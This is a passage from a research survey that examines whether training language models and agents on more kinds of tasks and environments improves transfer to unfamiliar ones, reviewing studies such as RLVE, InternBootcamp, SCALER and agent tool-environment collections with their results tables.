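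The same behaviour might come from a broad routine of trying combinations, remembering what led to reward and repeating it faster. This routine works in most XLand games with hidden rules because the generator builds them from chains of such combinations. AdA's failure on Spacer Tool fits this explanation. In that task, as in the example of the stopped database, the usual method is blocked but another is available, and AdA did not find it.

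Another result raises doubts about how deliberately AdA explores. The agent receives the number of remaining trials, but its first-trial score was the same whether it had one trial or eight. An agent that planned its exploration might give up some reward in the first of eight trials to learn more for the other seven. Bauer and colleagues note that ignoring the number of remaining trials may be the best policy in these tasks. Training also rewarded every trial and gave less weight to later rewards, which discourages giving up early reward.

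Designers can also build planning into an agent instead of relying on varied tasks to produce it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reports that agents handled unfamiliar tasks better when they could break a problem into smaller ones and attend only to its relevant parts. But most agents that planned by generating their own intermediate targets pursued even impossible ones. They performed much better once Zhao added a component that learned to reject such targets.

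None of these studies measured whether steering increases with the number of training tasks. Bauer and colleagues' two task pools would allow a first test. Agents trained on each pool could attempt many tasks like Spacer Tool, in which the usual method is blocked but another would work, along with ordinary tasks of equal difficulty. If the agents trained on the larger pool did better only on the ordinary tasks, they would have learned a better routine. If they also did better on the blocked tasks, that would be evidence that variety had made them better at finding other methods.

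## RLVE and InternBootcamp: rewarding language models on hundreds of kinds of puzzle

Two groups tested whether the number of tasks still matters when the learner is a pretrained language model instead of an agent trained from scratch. Their experiments, which rewarded models on growing collections of puzzles, are the closest counterpart to Super-NaturalInstructions. Li, Ye and colleagues trained on up to 512 kinds of task in *InternBootcamp* in August 2025, and Zeng and colleagues trained on up to 256 in *RLVE* three months later. Both found that models rewarded on more kinds of puzzle did better on test puzzles. But the test puzzles were not equally new in the two studies, and neither group tested how the number of tasks affects performance on anything other than puzzles.

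### How a puzzle becomes an environment

In RLVE's sorting environment, a text template asks for a list of numbers in ascending order, the generator supplies a random list, and the scorer sorts the same list and compares the two. If the list has N numbers and the model puts x of them in the right position, the reward is

(x/N)^10.

A perfect answer scores 1, an answer with nine of ten numbers in the right place scores 0.35, and one with half of them in the right place scores about 0.001. An answer of the wrong length scores −0.5, and one that the program can't read scores −1.

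Scoring an answer can be much easier than finding it. In the integration environment, the generator makes up a function, differentiates it and gives the model only the derivative. The scorer differentiates the model's answer and checks the result against the original derivative, so neither program has to integrate. Zeng and colleagues see this as a long-term advantage over imitation, because a program could reward solutions to problems that people can't easily solve.

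Each environment also has a difficulty level d. In the sorting environment, for example, a list has about 3 × 1.1^d numbers. Training starts at level 0 and moves up a level whenever the model gets at least 90% of its answers right at the hardest level reached so far, over at least 128 attempts. The generator picks problems evenly from the four hardest levels reached. Environments advance separately, and after 400 training steps on 256 environments, their hardest levels ranged from 0 to 12. All four models tested learned less when problems came from a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though that range covers all of these levels.

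This adjustment makes the comparison between few and many environments fairer. When difficulty is fixed and low, a model masters a single environment and then learns nothing more from it, so training on more environments could give better results simply because the model takes longer to master them all.

### From one environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues randomly set aside 50 of their 400 environments and generated 50 test problems from each. They randomly drew 256 training environments from the rest and chose the smaller training collections from those 256. The one-environment collection contains only multiplication. The four-environment collection adds division, sorting and a number game, and the 16-environment collection adds twelve more, such as finding the shortest path through a network.

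RLVE trained four models on each collection. One had 7 billion parameters and had only been pretrained. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to write out long reasoning, and two of them had also had further reward training. In all four, accuracy on the 50 held-out environments rose consistently with the size of the collection, including in one that had already been through more than 20,000 GPU hours of reward training on other problems.

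The team built only one collection of each size, and the smallest ones consist largely of elementary arithmetic, so the effect of the number of kinds of puzzle alone is uncertain. A model trained on four richer kinds might have done much better. In Siboni and Rostami's supervised experiments, the types of task in a mixture explained far more of the variation in transfer than the number of types did.

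The team also held out individual environments, whereas FLAN's designers held out whole clusters. One test environment is a version of Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and another version is among the 256 training environments. In another test environment, the model must find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, and the 256 include several other spanning-tree problems. The collection of 16 includes none of these similar puzzles, so part of the improvement between 16 and 256 may come from practice on puzzles that closely resemble the test ones. Scoring the test environments that have similar training puzzles separately from those that don't would show how large that part is.

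### From 8 tasks to 512

Li and colleagues wrote about 100 tasks by hand and used DeepSeek-R1 to write the programs for the rest. DeepSeek-R1 tended to simplify the tasks, and some of its programs could generate only a few problems. To catch bad programs, the team had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each task and discarded tasks on which it scored above 85% or below 3%. They inspected programs between these limits by hand and found that 71% had no obvious errors, 19% got the task wrong and 11% made it too easy. Further filtering left 704 tasks, but a set of 512 probably still included dozens with faulty scoring. Zeng and colleagues also tried automatic generation, found the quality hard to maintain, and built all 400 of their environments by hand.

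The InternBootcamp team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on random sets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 tasks for up to 500 steps. Every step used the same number of problems, so a model trained on more tasks had less practice on each. The test had 9,232 problems from 118 of the handwritten tasks. Scores rose with the number of training tasks, and the team describes the improvement as nearly linear.

The test tasks may not have been new to the model. Li and colleagues removed training problems that were identical to test problems, but they acknowledge that the categories of task may overlap. If all 118 test tasks were among the 704, a random set of 8 would contain 1.3 of them on average, and a set of 512 would contain about 86. The test score would then rise steeply even if practising a task helped only with that task. The real overlap may be smaller, but Zeng and colleagues raise the same objection,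 and it makes their own curve the better evidence of transfer to new tasks.

#### Why training on eight tasks collapsed

InternBootcamp is more informative about what happens during training. The team trained on four different sets of eight tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly got all its attempts at a problem right or all of them wrong. InternBootcamp's algorithm, like RLVE's, replaces such problems, so each step took more and more computation, and the team stopped these runs at step 300. With 32 tasks or more, the extra computation hardly grew.

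InternBootcamp concludes that more tasks make reward training more efficient and more effective. But its difficulty settings did not adapt to the model, and other results suggest that this contributed to the collapse. In RLVE, training on a single environment stalled in the same way when the difficulty was fixed and low, but continued when the difficulty adapted. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusted difficulty, and its model kept progressing to harder levels with only eight environments. Training on a small collection of environments need not collapse if they can keep producing problems that the model sometimes solves.

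#### Tasks the model learned only in a mixture

Li and colleagues also picked out three tasks on which the 7-billion-parameter model made no progress when it trained on each alone. One concerns unusual word order, one involves translating statements into logical notation, and one is a word puzzle. When the model trained on the 512-task mixture, which included all three, its scores on them began to rise substantially after about 300 steps.

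A likely explanation, which Cobbe and colleagues also gave for CoinRun's harder variant, is that practice on other tasks raised the model's success rate from almost nothing to a level high enough for it to learn from reward. But three selected examples don't show how common the effect is. To find out, the team would have to train models on many of the 512 tasks individually, and some tasks might be learnable alone but not in the mixture.

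### What carries over to mathematics, code and knowledge

Developers don't need models that solve Sudoku, so transfer to more useful work matters more than transfer to other puzzles. Zeng and colleagues measured transfer to such work with six benchmarks, four in mathematics, one in programming and one in logical reasoning. They started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the most previous reward training, which had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average benchmark score by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing the original training for about 3,600 GPU hours.

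This is strong evidence that puzzles can improve a model whose old training data no longer helps. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of tasks, because RLVE also supplied new problems and adapted their difficulty. A second comparison avoids the problem of old data by starting from a model that had not yet had any reward training for reasoning. It compared RLVE with DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. After the same number of steps, RLVE was about two points ahead on average. The two did about equally well on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, even though RLVE was not designed for mathematics. Only RLVE adapted the difficulty of its problems, so we can't credit all of its advantage to variety.

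InternBootcamp reports a less encouraging result and offers a rare comparison of supervision and reward on the same large collection of tasks. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, on all of the collection's more than 1,000 tasks. One version had only reward training, one had only supervised training, and one had supervised training followed by reward. For comparison, they also gave reward training to a related model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

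| Starting model | Training on InternBootcamp | Test puzzles | Average of nine other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| | Reward | 46.9 | 43.0 |
| | Supervision | 61.1 | 53.2 |
| | Supervision, then reward | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek's imitation of R1 | None | 31.5 | 52.5 |
| | Reward | 55.7 | 56.9 |

Reward alone nearly doubled the score on the puzzles but added only 0.7 points on the nine other benchmarks, which cover logic, knowledge, mathematics and programming. This is close to a null result for the skill conclusion, and it came from a collection of more than 1,000 tasks. The team had turned many questions from two of the nine benchmarks into training tasks, so those two are not fully independent. Reward changed their scores by less than a point each, one up and one down. Without them, the four averages for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are 42.9, 43.8,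 51.9 and 63.1, so the pattern is the same.

#### Whose reasoning did the supervised model learn?

Supervision on these tasks produced a generalization gain of 10.9 points, against 0.7 for reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The supervised model learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had learned to reason through reward training. The data comprised 55,000 of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to InternBootcamp problems and 11,000 mathematics examples from public sources. The reward-only model had to discover good reasoning without such examples, in at most 300 training steps.

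DeepSeek's own imitation model, which learned from R1's reasoning without any of the InternBootcamp tasks, scored 52.5 on the nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 53.2 of the model that learned from R1's solutions to the puzzles. On the puzzles themselves, it scored only 31.5, against 61.1 for the model trained on them. So the supervised model's gain outside the puzzles may come almost entirely from imitating R1, whatever problems R1 was solving, with the thousand tasks mainly improving performance on similar tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in starting point and amount of training data.

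A fair comparison of supervision and reward would need correct answers that don't come from a stronger reasoner. The team could have trained the model on its own successful attempts, or trained it on R1's solutions to 8, 32, 128 and 512 tasks and compared the effect of adding tasks with that in the reward runs.

#### Why reward helped more after supervision

The same reward training raised scores outside the puzzles by 0.7 points for the instruction-tuned model, 4.4 for DeepSeek's imitation model and 8.6 for the model that had first learned from R1's solutions. The gain depended heavily on what the model could do beforehand. Li and colleagues suggest that reward can't add knowledge but helps a model apply what it already knows.

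Part of the 8.6-point gain comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, where the score fell from 44.7 to 26.2 after supervision and then rose to 60.7 after reward. Guessing would score about 26.2, yet the supervised model had improved on two other broad tests of knowledge, so it may have failed to finish its answers or to state them in the required form. Reward would quickly correct either problem. Without this benchmark, reward after supervision adds 5.4 points. Most of that comes from mathematics, where the score on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 41.2 to 60.5.

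At the same time, the score on the test puzzles fell slightly, from 61.1 to 59.5, with large losses in cryptography and graphical puzzles. If reward had improved the model's mathematics by teaching it new puzzle-solving skills, its puzzle scores would probably have risen too. It seems more likely that reward elicited skills the model already had, in which case the particular training tasks would matter less.

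### How much the later tasks add

Studies from 2026 varied the number of rewarded tasks and measured performance on outside tests, which the two original projects had not done. SCALER covers the widest range of task counts. Xu and colleagues converted problems from programming competitions into 2,739 environments, in which the model has to work out a program's output without running any code. They trained two small pretrained models on nested sets of 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments.

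SCALER changes the difficulty d after each step according to

d_new = d + β(accuracy − target),

where β sets the speed of adjustment and d stays between zero and the environment's maximum. In RLVE the level only ever rises, while here it also falls when the model does badly. The system trains on 64 environments at a time and replaces any whose difficulty has stopped rising. Removing either mechanism lowered performance.

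In *ReSyn*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 418 environments. Keeping the total at about 16,000 problems, they compared 25 environments with 640 problems each, 100 with 160 each, and 400 with 40 each. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 environments with 300, using the same number of training problems for both. The optimization tasks in *Forge* provide a comparison at smaller numbers of tasks. The table gives average scores on benchmarks outside the training tasks, with the number of training tasks in brackets.

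| Study | Before reward training | Smaller collections | Largest collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forge* | 50.4 | 53.0 (3) | 53.6 (10) |
| He and colleagues | 65.9 | 71.2 (25), 69.9 (100) | 75.2 (400) |
| Xiang and colleagues | 49.2 | 50.2 (50) | 50.4 (300) |
| SCALER, 1.7 billion parameters | 25.7 | about 34 (8) | 40.2 (2,739) |
| SCALER, 4 billion parameters | 35.9 | about 52 (8) | 54.3 (2,739) |

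In every row, the smallest collection produced more than half of the total gain. Eight environments accounted for about 16 of the 18 points that SCALER's larger model gained, and three optimization tasks accounted for 2.6 of the *Forge* model's 3.2. SCALER's scores rose with each larger set, but going from 8 environments to 2,739 is more than eight doublings, so each doubling added an average of about 0.7 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger one.

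Much of the early gain may depend little on which tasks the model practises. SCALER's models had only been pretrained, and almost any reward training teaches such a model to reason at length and state its answer clearly. Rewarding the larger model on 7,500 ordinary mathematics problems brought it to 52.0, about the same as training on eight environments did. In *Forge*, training on mathematics alone led to an outside average of 53.9, slightly higher than training on all ten optimization tasks did. A developer who compared no reward training with reward training on hundreds of tasks would credit the number of tasks with a gain that could mostly have come from a few tasks or one familiar subject.

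The ReSyn result is the most favourable to large collections, but even there 100 environments did worse than 25. Repeated sampling of answers leaves an uncertainty of only about half a point in the scores, but that figure doesn't include the luck of which environments the team drew, which could easily account for the dip and for some of the gain at 400. The test, BIG-Bench Hard, also favours the larger set, because the team derived many of the environments' topics by showing a language model one problem from each task in that benchmark. A set of 400 covers nearly all of these topics, while a set of 25 can cover only some of them. Still, the model trained on the full collection also improved from 82.3% to 91.4% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, without any training data aimed at mathematics.

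The result of Xiang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the RLVE curve, because adding 250 environments raised their model's score by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Their recent 4-billion-parameter model had already been through extensive post-training and had little to gain from single-step puzzles of any kind. They also tested it on mathematics, programming, logic, instruction following and long documents, which are much further from the training tasks than RLVE's held-out puzzles are. Both results could be correct if training on more puzzles mostly improves performance on other puzzles.

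### When the additional tasks are different in kind

The supervised studies found that variety of content or format often mattered more than the number of tasks. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, tested this under reward with a fixed total of 20,000 programming problems. One group of runs used a single environment, in which the model writes a program from a description and examples. The other group split the problems equally among four environments: writing programs, predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

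Training on the four environments gave clearly better results in mathematics, which neither group of runs had practised. In programming, the model trained on four was slightly less likely to succeed at the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. This is a good result for variety, because only a quarter of that model's training problems involved writing programs, the skill the benchmark tests. By contrast, when Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of ordinary competition problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance hardly improved.

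#### Combining environments

Xiang and colleagues got more variety from the same environments by joining them. If one environment sorts a list and another adds up every second number in a list, the output of the first can be the input of the second. In some problems, the model has to carry out the chain in order, and it receives credit for each correct step before its first mistake. In others, it gets the starting value, the final value and a shuffled set of steps, and has to work out the order.

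| Environments in the pool | Used singly | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| 300 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

Before training, the model scored 49.2. Combining 50 environments helped more than adding 250 separate ones, and enlarging the pool helped more when the environments could be combined. The advantage of combining was larger in a 14-billion-parameter model, which rose from 48.2 to 48.8 with 300 separate environments and to 51.3 with combined ones.

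Combined problems are also harder, but one experiment suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the difference. When the team used only fixed-order chains and lengthened them from two steps to six, the problems became harder but the outside score stayed between 50.7 and 51.2. The full mixture, which also included shuffled steps and several problems at once, reached 51.9. These differences are small, but they suggest that asking for different kinds of reasoning about the same material helps more than adding steps.

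#### Transfer that hurts

Reward training on one kind of task can also damage performance on others. *Vero* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, trained separate models on each of six categories of task. Performance on the other categories often didn't improve or got worse. The worst losses were in describing images and following instructions, where training on any other category lowered one model's score by 16 to 36 points. Training on a mixture of all the categories eliminated the harm. Some of the damage came from the answer format, since rewarding only a short answer between markers teaches a model to stop writing descriptions.

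*Gym-V* (2026) found smaller effects in visual puzzles, and their size depended on the direction of transfer, as it had under supervision. Training on logic raised scores in a category called cognition by 11.0 points, while training on cognition raised logic scores by 5.8. Training on geometry lowered scores in some other categories, apparently because the model learned a default strategy that works in geometry and fails elsewhere. Training on a variety of tasks should discourage such a strategy, but only if the mixture includes tasks on which it fails.

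A mixture protects some abilities better than others. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used an artificial world of linked facts to control what the model saw in both pretraining and reward training. Training problems varied in the number of reasoning steps and the amount of distracting material. Covering both together worked better than increasing either alone. But the model became worse at abduction (working back from an outcome to the hidden event behind it) on problems outside the range covered by reward training.

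### When training reward rises and transfer stops

The regression experiments suggested that long training on too few tasks might eventually make a model worse at new ones. Reward training on puzzles shows a milder version of this effect. When Xiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, rewards rose faster and higher with 300 single environments than with combined ones. But the model trained on single environments peaked early on outside benchmarks, at an average of about 50.5, and was at 50.4 after 200 steps, while the model trained on combined environments was still improving.

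*LegoEnv* (2026) found much the same with 1,516 environments in which a 27-billion-parameter model uses software tools. Its pass rate on the test rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps and then fluctuated, while the training reward kept rising. Every saved version of the model scored above the starting point, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The collection was three times the size of InternBootcamp's largest random set, so a large number of environments is not enough by itself to keep transfer improving. SCALER's larger model, which received new environments whenever its progress on the current ones stalled, kept improving on outside benchmarks for more than 1,000 steps.

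## Agents that shop, search and use tools: transfer to unfamiliar environments

In every RLVE and InternBootcamp puzzle, the model reads a problem and writes an answer. An agent that shops on a website or repairs a program takes many steps, and each one affects what it can do next. In a new environment, the commands, the feedback and the consequences of an action may all be unfamiliar.

### Attempts, tasks and environments

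When developers say they are scaling up environments, they may mean that their agents make more attempts, work on more tasks, or act under more sets of rules. Zhang and colleagues define an environment by its rules, which cover the available actions and their effects, what the agent observes, and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a check for success. An attempt is the record of one try at a task.

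Suppose an agent tries eight times to buy a red jacket on a shopping site with a search box. Those are eight attempts at one task. Buying a lamp on the same site is another task, and a site with category menus instead of a search box is another environment. Two sites count as one environment if nothing the agent could do would reveal which one it was on, even if their code is different.

Zhang and colleagues concede that when the rules stay fixed after deployment, adding tasks may bring most of the practical benefit. They argue for adding environments when agents will meet new rules. Their argument rests on definitions and doesn't establish how much an agent gains from added tasks or from added environments.

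### Training in one environment, testing in four others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions with the help of a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves through a grid of rooms. The team gave each model reward training in one environment and tested it in all five. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, with its training environment in bold:

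| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training in one environment raised the score there by 15 to 65 points, and by as much as 78.6 points for the smaller model in ALFWorld. Scores in the other environments rose by an average of 3.4 points for the larger model and 3.3 for the smaller one. More than half of the larger model's gain in other environments came from BabyAI, where scores rose after training in any other environment. Without the BabyAI tests, the larger model's average gain is 1.7 points.

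The agents adapted much better to new tasks in a familiar environment than to unfamiliar environments. Training the larger model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer who tested an agent only on new tasks in its training environment would greatly overestimate how well it performs in other environments.

#### Depending on a list of actions

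BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. After training on BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that the agent came to depend on the list, so it reasoned less well over long tasks and often failed to produce a valid action without it. If they are right, the agent had learned a task-specific heuristic of picking from a list.

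The rest of their results fit this explanation less well. The smaller model had the same training with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, though its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The larger model got slightly better in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't list actions either. So something more specific than the missing list must have hurt the larger model in WebShop. Repeating the BabyAI training with the list hidden would show how much of the damage the list caused.

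#### Learning to search

By contrast, SearchQA training raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points in the larger model and 7.7 in the smaller one. Xi and colleagues compared the agents' attempts at one purchase. The untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the search bar, got a page of irrelevant products and chose from the wrong category. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked out the relevant information from the results.

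Both environments reward a well-chosen query, so the skill remained useful when the website and the goal changed. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. WebShop training added only about two points in SearchQA, where an agent often has to refine a query that has failed. In an example that Xi and colleagues describe, an agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search until it ran out of turns.

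### Training in more than one environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. As they report, the model kept most of what it had learned in the first environment, where its score fell by an average of about two points during the second stage. In the second environment, their full results show that it scored lower than a model trained only there in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20, although they report that it did as well or better. Training first in one environment therefore gave the model no general advantage by the end of training in the next.

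In the same results, training in a second environment hardly improved average transfer to the three that remained unfamiliar. The average gain over the untrained model was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The choice of environments mattered far more. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the three other scores by an average of 15 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by an average of 5.

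The order of the training environments also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it good preparation for SearchQA, which accepts only exact actions and gives little feedback.

They then trained one model on a random mixture of all five environments and others on the five in sequence. Both methods produced models that did well in nearly every environment, although training in sequence caused some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. This result is useful to a developer who knows which environments the agent will face. The experiment doesn't measure transfer to unfamiliar environments, because it used all five for training.

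### What makes an environment good preparation

If training in two environments can help or hurt depending on which they are, a developer needs a way to choose them. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of training environments that predict how well an agent will do in other environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck).

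The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so reward training had few successes to reinforce. The team therefore prepared two starting models. They trained one briefly with reward in WebShop. They trained the other with supervision on expert demonstrations in SciWorld and on the original model's own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld.

When reward training started from the supervised model, training in any one of the four environments lowered the score in all the others. The average loss was about four points, whereas the agents of Xi and colleagues gained three. This is likely in part because the model had just practised three of the four environments and could lose the skills it had recently learned. The two teams also used different model families.

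The losses varied with the training environment. Liu and colleagues measured how much information an environment presents by the average number of characters in an observation. They measured how much planning it requires by the average number of steps in the starting model's attempts, counting every failure as 50 steps.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Average change elsewhere (points) |
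|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Training in the two environments that are high on both measures reduced performance elsewhere the least. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that agents lose more elsewhere simply because they improve more in the environment they trained in. Doubling the training in Sokoban raised the gain there from 36 to 68 points, more than the gain in ALFWorld, and the model still did better elsewhere than models trained in ALFWorld or WebShop.

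#### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues tested whether richer observations cause better transfer by adding irrelevant text to about half of the attempts during training. In ALFWorld, for instance, they might add that the wall is blue, or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. They kept the goals, actions and rewards the same.

From the supervised starting point, this raised the combined score in the other environments by 7.0% after training on ALFWorld, 33.4% after WebShop and 5.7% after Sokoban, or an average of 1.2, 4.4 and 1.3 points. For the other starting model, the reported percentages don't match the reported scores, but calculating from the scores also gives improvements, of about 20%, 22% and 30%. That model improved mostly in WebShop and ALFWorld and got worse in Sokoban.

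This is causal evidence, because only the text changed, but it does not show that useful information would have the same effect. An agent that practises with random distractions may learn to ignore what doesn't matter, or may stop relying on the exact wording of its training environment. The intervention also reversed only part of the decline. With the supervised starting point, eight of the nine scores outside the training environment stayed below their levels before reward training. Liu and colleagues did not manipulate planning demands, so the planning half of their account still rests on the correlation.

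Supervised preparation helped the agent retain its performance in the environments it covered, but made performance less stable in Sokoban, which it left out. Later training on Sokoban lowered the WebShop score by 56% without this preparation and by 11% with it. Later training on WebShop raised the Sokoban score by 2% without the preparation but lowered it by 36% with it. Starting with supervised training on a narrow set of environments may therefore make an agent more fragile outside that set.

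#### Does realism help?

Liu and colleagues found that an environment's realism was a poor predictor of how well training in it transferred. Training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, gave the model a higher score in the simulated laboratory than training on realistic household chores did. In *Corecraft*, Mehta (2026) credits realism with a larger role. Mehta trained GLM 4.6, a large language model, in a single detailed simulation of customer support, with tasks and scoring guides written by experts. The model's pass rate on new tasks in that simulation rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on two outside tests of tool use improved by 4.5% and 7.4%.

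Training in one good environment can evidently produce some transfer, but the larger gain outside that environment came on a test of retail customer service, which is similar to the training tasks. To attribute the gains to realism, researchers would also need to train the same model in a cruder simulation with equally good tasks.

### Growing collections of tool environments

Xi, Liu and their colleagues used a handful of environments that other researchers had built by hand. Several teams now use language models to write tool environments, which lets them vary the number of environments over a wider range. Each environment is typically a database and a set of functions for reading and changing it.

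*Agent World Model* (2026) compares reward training on 10, 100 and 526 such environments. With 10, performance on outside tests fell badly, which the team attributes to overfitting. It improved substantially with 100 and further with 526. This is among the clearest signs that reward training can require a minimum variety of environments before it helps an agent elsewhere.

*EnvScaler* (2026) reports a supervised comparison, in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned from example conversations in growing numbers of environments. Scores on two outside tests rose fastest over the first 20 environments and more slowly after that. There was no initial collapse, but the two projects differ in much besides the training method. The paper also reports that the gains didn't depend mainly on how closely a training environment resembled the test ones.

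The largest of these collections, described in *Agent-World* (2026), has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. Its makers, at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, used agents to search the web for data on a topic, assemble a database and write tools for it. They kept a tool if it ran and passed more than half of its tests, which were also machine-written. In a review of such systems, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026), Jiaxin Zhang reports that the model's average score roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off.

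#### EnvFactory's mixture of supervision and reward

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, built only 85 environments, in fields such as finance, travel and office work, with 842 tools in total. They trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and on the full set. All three models scored higher with each increase in the number of environments on BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns of conversation.

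The gain from 75 to 85 environments was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, and the team suggests that later environments may overlap with earlier ones. But the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before. Log-linear growth would also make the last gain less than a third as large as the previous one. Three sizes covering less than one doubling can't show whether the curve is flattening.

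Nor can the curve show what reward contributed, because each subset supplied both kinds of training. The models first learned from supplied conversations and then received rewards for matching reference tool calls and reaching the right final state of the database. With all 85 environments, the team also tested the stages separately:

| Parameters | No training | Supervision only | Reward only | Supervision, then reward |
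|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16.8 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 28.4 |
| 4 billion | 33.5 | 44.3 | 41.4 | 48.5 |
| 8 billion | 41.3 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 49.0 |

Supervision alone did better than reward alone at every model size, and the combination did best. Reward alone achieved little with the smallest model, perhaps because that model rarely succeeded at first. The improvement in performance from 50 to 85 environments could come mainly from better examples for supervised training, mainly from reward, or from both. Training on the three subsets with each method separately would show which.

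Xu, Wang and colleagues also ran the published models of two competing projects through the same tests. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 29.2 before training, 33.4 after training on EnvFactory's 85 environments, 32.7 after EnvScaler's 191 and 28.7 after 526 from *Agent World Model*. The models trained on more environments did not score higher. As in the supervised collections, the contents and the training method can easily matter more than the number. The *Agent World Model* version, for instance, had no supervised stage.

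#### When more environments hurt

For agents that interpret images, training on more environments can lower performance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, assembled 200 visual environments and increased the number used in training while keeping total computation fixed. Performance went up and down instead of rising steadily.

Zhu and colleagues then compared image and text versions of the same environments. In text, models trained separately in each environment averaged 70.4, and a single model trained on the mixture scored 69.5. With images, the figures were 48.4 and 43.2. The rules were identical in both versions, so conflicting rules can't explain why training on the mixture lowered scores more with images. They found that the updates from different environments opposed one another more strongly in the image version.

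To address this, they chose environments by the abilities each one exercises, such as locating a target. They identified 72 core abilities, then repeatedly added the environment that covered the most abilities not yet covered, penalizing similarity to those already chosen and conflicting updates. Thirty environments covered all 72 abilities, and training on a subset chosen this way could give better results than training on all 200.

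### What each kind of addition is worth

None of these studies compares new environments with new tasks or extra attempts under the same conditions. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did so in October 2026. They varied one of the three while holding the other two at fixed, high values, and fitted the curve

−log p = L∞ + K D^(−α),

where p is the success rate on held-out tests, D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts per task, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. K and α are fitted. Each doubling of D multiplies the removable part of the loss, K D^(−α), by 2^(−α), so a larger α means that additions help more.

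For an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with a programming tool, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25% of the removable loss, doubling the tasks 16%, and doubling the attempts 7%. The team kept the number of updates the same throughout, and kept the amount of practice the same when varying environments or tasks, so longer training can't explain those two curves. The team found the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and field it tested.

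This is the best evidence so far that reward-trained agents benefit from variety itself. Each doubling removes a fixed share of what is left, so the gains must eventually shrink, unlike the log-linear growth in Super-NaturalInstructions. The two curves still look alike over a short range.

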